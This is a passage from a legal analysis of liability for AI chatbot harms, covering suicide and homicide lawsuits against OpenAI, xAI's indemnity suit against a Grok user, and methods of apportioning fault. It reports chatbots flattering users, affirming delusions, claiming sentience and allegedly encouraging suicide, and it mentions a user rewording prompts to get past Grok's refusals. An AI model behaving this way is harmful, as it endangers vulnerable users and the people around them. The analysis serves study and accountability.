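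The terms of use are even weaker as a contract. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Manufacturers also cannot use a contract to escape strict liability to consumers, a rule the California Supreme Court applied to a car maker in 1964. The terms may still be relevant as a warning if Adam read them.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

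A defendant can be at fault and still avoid liability if something else, called an intervening cause, broke the connection between its conduct and the harm. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause because they saw it as the free choice of the person who died.

*Tate v. Canonica* (1960) is California's leading statement of the exception. A defendant can be liable for a suicide if their negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled it, because the suicide is then an independent cause. The court was more willing to allow claims against a defendant who meant to cause serious distress.

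This creates a problem for both sides in *Raine*. OpenAI wants a jury to hear about Adam's years of earlier illness, because it suggests that he might have died anyway. But the more ill he was, the harder it is to call his death a free choice. The parents need to show that he had lost control, but OpenAI will quote the messages in which he seemed to plan and reflect. Henderson and colleagues worried that the law encourages defendants to portray the victim as unstable, but under *Tate* that portrayal could weaken the defense.

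Earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim. A harm can have several causes, and each need only be a *substantial factor*, meaning more than remote or trivial. OpenAI could be liable if Adam was already at risk and ChatGPT's replies made the difference, but not if he would have died at about the same time without them.

The parents can also answer the traditional rule more directly by arguing that suicide can hardly count as an unexpected interruption if the safeguards existed to prevent it. Hospitals can be liable on this basis for the suicides of patients in their care. But hospitals have taken charge of the patient, and in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) the California Supreme Court refused to place a similar duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. OpenAI can argue that it had even less of a relationship with Adam. The parents can reply that the pastors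 were accused mainly of failing to send the young man to a doctor, while ChatGPT allegedly encouraged and instructed Adam.

### How saved memory works

ChatGPT's memory feature appears in many of the complaints, and it changes what the user "supplied" to any particular answer. A language model does not learn from each user as it goes along, because its weights stay the same. Within one conversation, it processes the earlier messages again whenever it writes a reply. Saved memory carries information across conversations:

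1. The user writes something about themselves, such as "my family never listens to me".
2. The system turns it into a short note and stores the note with the account.
3. When the user starts a new conversation, the service adds the stored notes to the hidden text that the model receives.
4. The model writes its reply as if the note were an established fact about the user.

If ChatGPT saves a note of a remark the user made on a bad evening in January, that note can shape an answer in March, when the user has only asked how to apologise to a sister. The user wrote the remark, so OpenAI can say that the system merely preserved it. But the user didn't decide to bring it into the March conversation, and the note may have left out whatever made the remark tentative. OpenAI lets users view and delete these notes, although someone in distress is unlikely to check them.

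On 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the feature so that ChatGPT could also draw on past chats in general. His lawyers will therefore probably need to rely on the older system of saved notes.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues tested whether memory makes a model more agreeable. They collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. Summaries of the user, which resemble saved memories, increased excessive agreement the most, by 45 percent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Effects were smaller or mixed for other models and other kinds of context. In May 2025, OpenAI had written that memory sometimes worsened flattery but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The experiment makes the families' theory plausible, but a sample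 of 38 people is too small to settle whether it holds for ChatGPT.

### Testing whether models reinforce delusions

Researchers can't ethically leave delusional people alone with a chatbot to study the effects, so most simulate the user. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each. In each conversation, a simulated user slid further into a delusion, such as having a divine mission or being loved by an AI, and moved towards doing something harmful. The danger was explicit in half the scenarios and implied in the rest. Eight models each answered every turn, giving 1,536 replies.

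The researchers scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for amplifying it, and the average was 0.91. A second score, for helping with the harmful plan, averaged 0.69 on the same scale. The models suggested help or another safety measure in only about 37 percent of the turns where one was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They performed worse when the danger was implied, as it often is in real distress.

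The replies varied widely in how much they agreed, so the average of 0.91 does not mean that most agreed mildly. The reported standard deviation of 0.88 implies that roughly a third of the replies got the maximum score and more than two fifths got zero. Scores also differed widely between models, which would weaken a company's argument that no chatbot could do better.

Tests with scripted users are limited because the script continues into the delusion whatever the model replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) avoided this problem by examining 391,562 real messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience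 were much more common in longer conversations. This is consistent with chatbots drawing people in, but people who are already attached to a chatbot also write to it for longer. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the study can't show how often such conversations end well.

A broader sample gives a better idea of how common such problems are. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking among other things for exchanges that could seriously distort a user's grasp of reality. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained a severe case of the problems they looked for. Even at that rate, many people are affected, because hundreds of millions use these systems.

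*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) uses a milder setting but measures the effect on the person reading, which none of the above does. Its two experiments involved 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more flattering without intending to, which supports the families' claim that the problem lies in the design.

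OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had new tests simulating extended conversations about mental health, but gave no results (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). *Raine* concerns GPT-4o as it was between late 2024 and April 2025, so a newer model's score is only indirect evidence. Adam could not have used the notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days, because OpenAI released it on 25 April, two weeks after he died.

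### From a design to one death

Tests like these can show that a model tends to affirm what distressed users say, that a competing model does so less, and that the company could have discovered this before release. These findings are relevant to whether the design was defective and the danger foreseeable. The tests do not establish whether the design caused a particular person's death.

Suppose researchers did know the effect on suicide, and found that among a million users with a history like Adam's, 10 would die in a given month without a certain feature and 15 with it. The feature would be responsible for 5 of the 15 deaths, or a third. Nobody could tell from the statistics alone which 5, so each family that blamed the feature would have only about a one-in-three chance of being right. In general, if a feature multiplies the risk by *R*, it causes (*R* − 1)/*R* of the deaths, which is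 more than half only when the risk more than doubles. An American civil plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, and some courts have required a doubling of risk when statistics are the main evidence, as in claims that a drug caused birth defects.

No one has measured *R* for any chatbot. Even the best of these experiments scores replies or attitudes, not deaths.

Unlike plaintiffs in drug cases, however, the families have a dated record of the exposure. A transcript can show whether a plan existed before the chatbot discussed it, whether the user wavered, and how the chatbot replied at that moment. If Adam wrote that he wanted to tell someone and ChatGPT dissuaded him, that would be much better evidence than any benchmark. The transcript would still leave out what happened offline, including with the people he said had ignored him. A survivor can fill some of that gap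 by testifying. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes such a plaintiff, who says the chatbot drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

### When the user kills someone else

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoia over months and validated his belief that his mother was a threat to him. The case is in the coordinated group in San Francisco.

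Several of OpenAI's arguments against the Raines don't work against Adams, who had not accepted any terms of use, ignored any warning or misused ChatGPT. California has also allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969. OpenAI can argue instead that a man deliberately killed her, and a jury will find it easier to put most of the blame on him than on a boy who harmed only himself.

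A defendant can still be responsible for harm caused by someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. Reckless driving was an obvious result of setting up a race on public roads. OpenAI, by contrast, did not set out to make anyone fear his mother, and most people with paranoid delusions never kill. The estate's best evidence would be messages in which Soelberg called his mother a danger and ChatGPT agreed.

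Soelberg's own estate has also sued, in federal court. Its suit treats him as a victim and concerns what ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI asked for a pause because of the state lawsuit, but Judge Richard Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck* about three weeks earlier, refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not rule on the merits. Separate juries in the two cases could reach different conclusions about the same months of conversation.

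The provider's knowledge matters more when a third person is in danger. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a California therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot's provider is not a therapist, and usually no employee reads the conversation. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

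That argument will be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Edelson PC, which has filed seven lawsuits on behalf of families there, alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the killer's account eight months earlier and that a safety team considered the threat credible and wanted to tell the police. Managers allegedly overruled the team and closed the account, and the user then opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. If the rest is true, the claim would be about people at OpenAI who read a warning and did not report it, and would hardly depend on what ChatGPT wrote.

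A court can also step in before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that within days a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May. Like the Amsterdam judge in the Grok case, he could order this without first deciding how much of the harm was OpenAI's fault.

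## xAI v. Harwood: dividing the loss between user and provider

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, accusing him of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children to Grok and using them to make sexual images. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, as Brittain (2026) reports in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. The criminal case is separate from the lawsuit, and xAI has yet to prove its allegations.

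While victims and governments want xAI to pay in the other lawsuits over Grok's images, in this one xAI wants a user to pay, partly for lawsuits that victims might bring against the company. If a victim can hold both xAI and the user liable, someone has to decide which of them ultimately bears the loss.

### A neutral tool that sometimes refused

In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). xAI says that Harwood opened accounts under false names, that Grok refused many of his requests, and that he kept rewording them to get past its safeguards. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) places the alleged uploads between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026.

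The refusals are good evidence that xAI had made some effort and that the user knew what he was doing. They are less consistent with the Section 230 sense of "neutral", since Grok evidently distinguished between lawful and unlawful requests some of the time. A service does not lose its Section 230 defence by blocking some material, but the refusals could help a victim prove that xAI was careless. If Grok detected repeated requests for abuse images, the victim can ask why the uploads continued for ten weeks, the last five of them after X announced new restrictions on 14 January. Tech Brew also points out that xAI had released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images the previous August.

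xAI wants damages, without naming a sum, and a permanent ban on Harwood's use of Grok. It also wants a declaration that he broke its terms of service, according to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. Finally, it wants him to cover the cost of defending any lawsuits his alleged victims bring. A week after the filing, Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) found no sign that any of them had sued xAI. Federal courts generally avoid ruling on losses that may never occur, so this last request may be premature.

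The closest precedent Tech Brew cites is a 2024 lawsuit in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. xAI relies mainly on its contract with him, so its claim for legal costs depends on whether he agreed to that contract and what it covers.

Judge Reed O'Connor is presiding over the case in the federal court for northern Texas. According to Stanciuc, Harwood had not responded publicly by mid-July. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported an answer from him or a ruling.

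### Whether the indemnity clause binds a user

The clause, as Techdirt quotes it from the complaint, requires users to cover xAI's losses and legal fees from claims related to "your User Content or Outputs". Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from that June, both the prompt and the output are the user's content, and the user is responsible for them. That definition applies only between xAI and its user, so a court hearing a victim's claim would still have to decide who created the picture.

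The same terms could hurt xAI in Europe. They let the company publish users' content and display it in public forums for any purpose. The Court of Justice counted similar rights against Russmedia when it found the marketplace was a joint controller.

Whether users accept such terms depends largely on the design of the sign-up page. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) explains that courts often enforce terms when users tick a box or click a button to agree, but are less willing to when the page only links to the terms. Grok's sign-up page falls between the two because it shows a notice with a link but doesn't ask users to confirm that they agree. In a case about the website JustAnswer, the Ninth Circuit (2025) found that a page of this kind had not created a contract.

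Two judges in northern California have since reached the same conclusion about Grok. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, xAI tried to move a privacy lawsuit to Texas under its terms. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August 2026 because the user "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" (quoted in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*). The notice was in small, pale type at the bottom of a black screen, below a line for people who already had an account. A new user would probably stop reading at that line (Goldman, *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*). On 22 October Judge Noël Wise adopted this reasoning and refused to send a dispute over subscription renewals to private arbitration (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026)).

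These rulings apply California law and do not bind O'Connor. But they concern whether the whole contract was formed, so a user who never accepted the terms never promised to indemnify xAI either. xAI would have a better case if it could show that Harwood had read the terms. He may have learned from Grok's refusals that his requests were forbidden, but he wouldn't have learned from them that he might owe the company's legal bills.

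xAI must also show which version he accepted. The clause in the complaint is worded differently from the one in the June 2025 terms. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation To xAI*, an automated record of companies' terms, still shows the older wording in May 2026, three months after the alleged uploads ended. Both versions are broad, so the difference would matter mainly if xAI couldn't prove that he had accepted the one it quotes.

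Texas law, which the 2025 terms specify, creates a bigger obstacle. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that an indemnity covers a company's own negligence only if the contract states this specifically. In *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates* (1994), the same court applied this rule to the cost of defending a negligence claim, whether or not the claim succeeds. Neither version of xAI's clause mentions negligence by xAI. Victims who sue xAI are likely to allege that it designed Grok carelessly, and the clause may not cover the cost of defending those claims.

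The problem with the sign-up page is easier to solve. Goldman says the changes needed would be trivially easy, and a box for new users to tick would probably be enough. The 27 October version of the *Terms of Service* (2026) from SpaceXSI, which now offers Grok, still treats using the service as one way of accepting the terms, and that doesn't make the notice any easier to see.

### What the clause means for victims

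The clause does not bind a victim who has no account. If that victim's claim succeeds, xAI pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from its user.

The clause could still hurt the victim indirectly. Suppose the user has $50,000 and owes far more. If xAI also has a valid claim against the user, it may compete with the victim for the same money. This matters less if xAI has already paid the victim in full, but legal costs can build up long before then.

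xAI can use other parts of the contract against victims who do have accounts. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, saying that Grok had created intimate images of her without her consent. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by bringing her case in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The 2025 terms also limit xAI's liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. xAI might invoke this limit against a victim who used Grok for something else, although courts are often reluctant to let a contract excuse serious wrongdoing.

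An indemnity is worth no more than the person who gave it can pay. Someone facing prison is unlikely to have a million dollars, and household insurance policies usually exclude deliberate harm. xAI says it suspended more than 52,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, and suing that many people one at a time would cost far more than most of them could repay. The lawsuit may be more useful as a warning to other users, or as support for xAI's argument elsewhere that its users are to blame, than as a way to recover money.

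### Who gets protection from providers

ConductAtlas counts such clauses on 225 of the 343 platforms it tracks, though software does the classifying. Their breadth varies. OpenAI's December 2024 terms, for example, required an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

Providers have offered more protection to businesses that pay them. In the last four months of 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend certain paying customers against copyright or other intellectual property claims over outputs. Microsoft's promise applies only if customers use the filters built into its products. Consumers generally don't benefit, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* state that the services they cover are "not for consumer use".

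It makes sense for the provider to bear the risk of copyright claims, because it chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. But that reasoning also applies to an ordinary subscriber who asks an innocent question and receives copied text. The difference in protection probably has more to do with bargaining power, since a large company can insist on protection before it buys. These promises also don't cover defamation or fake sexual images, so a business whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of theft would need a separate agreement or insurance.

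### Dividing a million dollars

Even without an indemnity clause, the law gives a provider some protection against paying for its user's fault. Suppose a user asks for a harmful picture of someone else, the provider's system makes it, and another company's platform spreads it. The person in the picture suffers a $1,000,000 loss. A jury finds the user 70 percent at fault, the provider 20 percent and the platform 10 percent.

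Under *several liability*, each of them owes only its own share: $700,000, $200,000 and $100,000. The victim must collect from all three, and if the user has no money, the victim loses $700,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one defendant. A provider that pays it all can then demand $700,000 from the user and $100,000 from the platform, a right called *contribution*. If the user has no money, the provider gets back only the platform's $100,000 and bears $900,000 of the loss, although the jury assigned it only 20 percent of the fault.

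*Reallocation* divides the unpaid share among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The provider is twice as much at fault as the platform, so it takes on two thirds of the user's $700,000 and the platform one third.

| Rule | User pays | Provider pays | Platform pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, everyone can pay | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
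| Several, user has no money | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, everyone can pay, after contribution | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, user has no money, provider pays first | $0 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several with reallocation, user has no money | $0 | $666,667 | $333,333 | $1,000,000 |

If everyone at fault can pay, the rule affects only who has to collect from whom, but if the user has no money, it decides who loses $700,000. Under several liability, the victim bears that loss, despite being the only one of the four without any fault. Joint liability can be hard on a platform that was 10 percent at fault, but the platform, unlike the victim, did something wrong.

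American states combine these rules in different ways. In Texas, a defendant generally owes more than its own share only if it bears more than half the responsibility. The user would therefore owe the full $1 million and the provider only $200,000, which leaves the victim with $300,000 if the user can't pay. Texas also lets a jury assign responsibility to people outside the lawsuit, including an unidentified criminal, so a provider could put most of the blame on an anonymous user.

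California keeps joint liability for financial losses, such as lost wages and the cost of therapy, but makes liability for distress several, so each defendant owes only its own share. If $200,000 of the $1 million is financial and the rest is for distress, the provider owes at most $200,000 plus a fifth of $800,000, or $360,000. The platform owes another $80,000 for distress, so the victim receives $440,000 if the user has no money. This matters a great deal to people depicted in fake sexual images, because their loss is often mostly distress.

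Some courts refuse to reduce a careless defendant's liability on account of another person's deliberate act if the defendant should have guarded against that act. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), where a psychiatric patient attacked a nurse, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist's negligence should not be compared with the patient's intentional violence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes such a defendant liable for the attacker's share as well as its own. Under that rule, the provider in the example would owe up to $900,000. The reasoning suits a provider whose fault is weak safeguards, because safeguards exist mainly to stop deliberate misuse.

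Contribution also limits what an indemnity clause adds. If the user can pay, a provider that paid the whole loss is already entitled to recover everything above its own $200,000 share through contribution. A valid indemnity could shift that $200,000 and the provider's legal fees to the user, but under Texas law only if the clause clearly covered the provider's own negligence.

### When the injured person is also at fault

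Now suppose the user suffers the $1,000,000 loss and is 40 percent at fault. If the provider is still twice as much at fault as the platform, their shares become 40 and 20 percent. In most American states the user's award falls by the user's own share, to $600,000. Under several liability, the provider owes $400,000 and the platform owes $200,000.

If the platform can't pay, the user receives $400,000 under several liability, while joint liability lets the user collect the full $600,000 from the provider. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, divides the unpaid share among the remaining parties at fault, including the injured person. Because the user and the provider are equally at fault, each absorbs half of the unpaid $200,000, and the user receives $500,000.

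The user's share of fault can also defeat the claim altogether. A user who is 60 percent at fault still recovers $400,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars recovery by anyone more than half responsible. In a few states, including Alabama and Maryland, even slight fault generally defeats a negligence claim. The misuse OpenAI alleges in *Raine* could therefore reduce a provider's liability much more in one state than in another.

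### The European rule for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats a third person's fault and the injured person's fault differently. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. As under American strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless.

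Under Article 13, this liability is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also helped cause the damage. It may be reduced or excluded if the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault.

Under the directive, the provider in the first example would owe the victim the whole $1,000,000 despite the user's 70 percent share, if its system was defective and the loss was of a kind the directive covers. The provider could then claim against the user under national law, so it, rather than the victim, would bear the risk that the user could not pay. If the injured person is the user and is 40 percent at fault, a court could reduce the award to $600,000, but the directive sets no formula for the reduction.

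The 1985 directive it replaces had a nearly identical rule about third parties. The main change for AI providers is that they can no longer argue that software is not a product, though they can still argue that their product is not defective. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some misuse, but a system is not defective just because a determined user once got past its safeguards.

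The directive also limits the types of damage it covers to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A woman who develops a diagnosed illness after someone makes a fake sexual picture of her might have a claim, but the invasion of her privacy is not enough by itself. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief would usually have to rely on defamation or data protection law. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so providers can argue that bad advice differs from bad software.

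Article 15 prevents a company from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim. A provider also should not be able to compensate an injured user and then recover the money through an indemnity clause, since that would have the same effect as excluding its liability.

### Trying to measure each share

The 70, 20 and 10 percent in the example are a jury's judgment. Researchers can measure something more precise, which is how much the risk of harm depends on the prompt and how much on the model. They could send a harmful prompt and a neutral one to the provider's model, repeat both with a better-guarded model, and count how often each combination produces harmful output. Suppose they found these probabilities, which are invented:

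| | Better-guarded model | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0 | 0.01 |
| Harmful prompt | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The harmful prompt and this model together produce harm 60 percent of the time. Changing only the prompt raises the probability of harm from 0 to 5 percent, and changing only the model raises it from 0 to 1 percent, so most of the risk appears only when both are present.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, handles this by averaging over the order in which the contributors arrive:

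- **User.** If the harmful prompt arrives first, it adds 0.05. If it arrives after the model, it adds 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. The average is 0.32.
- **Model.** If this model arrives first, it adds 0.01. If it arrives after the prompt, it adds 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The average is 0.28.

The two values add up to 0.60, so the user's causal share is about 53 percent and the model's about 47 percent. With a thousand runs of each combination, the margin of error on the 0.60 figure would be only about three percentage points.

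The choice of comparison matters much more than that. If the better-guarded model failed 30 percent of the time instead of 5, the user's share would rise to 74 percent and this model's would fall to 26 simply because the competing model was worse. A court would have to decide whether to compare the model with a typical rival, the best one available or one the provider could reasonably have built.

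Persistence also changes the result. If a user makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that even a model with a 5 percent failure rate will fail at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Compared with someone who sends 50 neutral prompts, the user's share rises to about 76 percent. But a careful provider might close the account after five attempts, which would cut the better-guarded system's risk to about 23 percent. In a case like the one xAI describes, the comparison should therefore include rules for suspending accounts as well as the model's refusals.

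### Other measures, and why they do not measure fault

Xie, Qi and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024), which estimates how much of an output's information comes from the user. Roughly, it compares how predictable the text is to a model with and without the user's input. If a text takes 1,000 bits to specify without the prompt and 400 with it, the prompt accounts for 600 bits, or 60 percent.

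The researchers meant the measure for originality, and it suits that purpose better than liability. When a system changes "my neighbour took my bike" to "my neighbour stole my bike", it adds very little information but introduces the entire accusation of crime. A user who dictates a long, harmless letter could have a contribution of 95 percent even if the system wrote the only defamatory sentence.

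In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern measure a party's causal responsibility by counting how many other things would have to change before that party's conduct became decisive. If that number is *k*, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1.

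If a harmful picture required both the user's prompt and the provider's weak safeguards, the user and the provider would each also have a responsibility of 1. That describes the cause reasonably well, but a court can't divide a million dollars by assigning 100 percent to each.

Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also considers what each party could be expected to know. That brings the measure closer to negligence, which depends on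 what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but someone still has to decide what to expect of each party.

A party's fault can differ from its causal share. Someone who asks an honest question about a neighbour helps to cause the false answer, which would not exist without the question, but is not at fault. A provider that took every reasonable precaution might have a causal share of 47 percent and owe nothing under negligence law. If it knew that a safeguard was failing and left the feature on to keep subscribers, its fault would be much greater, though the four probabilities would be the same.

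The *Restatement* accordingly tells juries to consider how strongly each person's conduct was connected to the harm and the nature of that conduct, including awareness of the risk and any intention to cause harm. A test like the one above helps assess the causal connection but not intention, which is often the main difference between a user who wants to humiliate someone and a provider that should have been more careful.

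Ferey and Dehez, in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), discuss a version of the calculation that can account for such differences by weighting the parties unequally. In the invented example, the prompt alone accounts for 0.05 of the risk and the model alone for 0.01. The remaining 0.54 arises only from the combination, and the ordinary Shapley value splits it equally. If a jury considered the user four times as blameworthy as the provider, it could split that part 80 to 20, which would give the user about 80 percent of the total and the provider about 20. The jury's view of their conduct would then determine how nine tenths of the risk was divided, and the experiment would determine only the other tenth.
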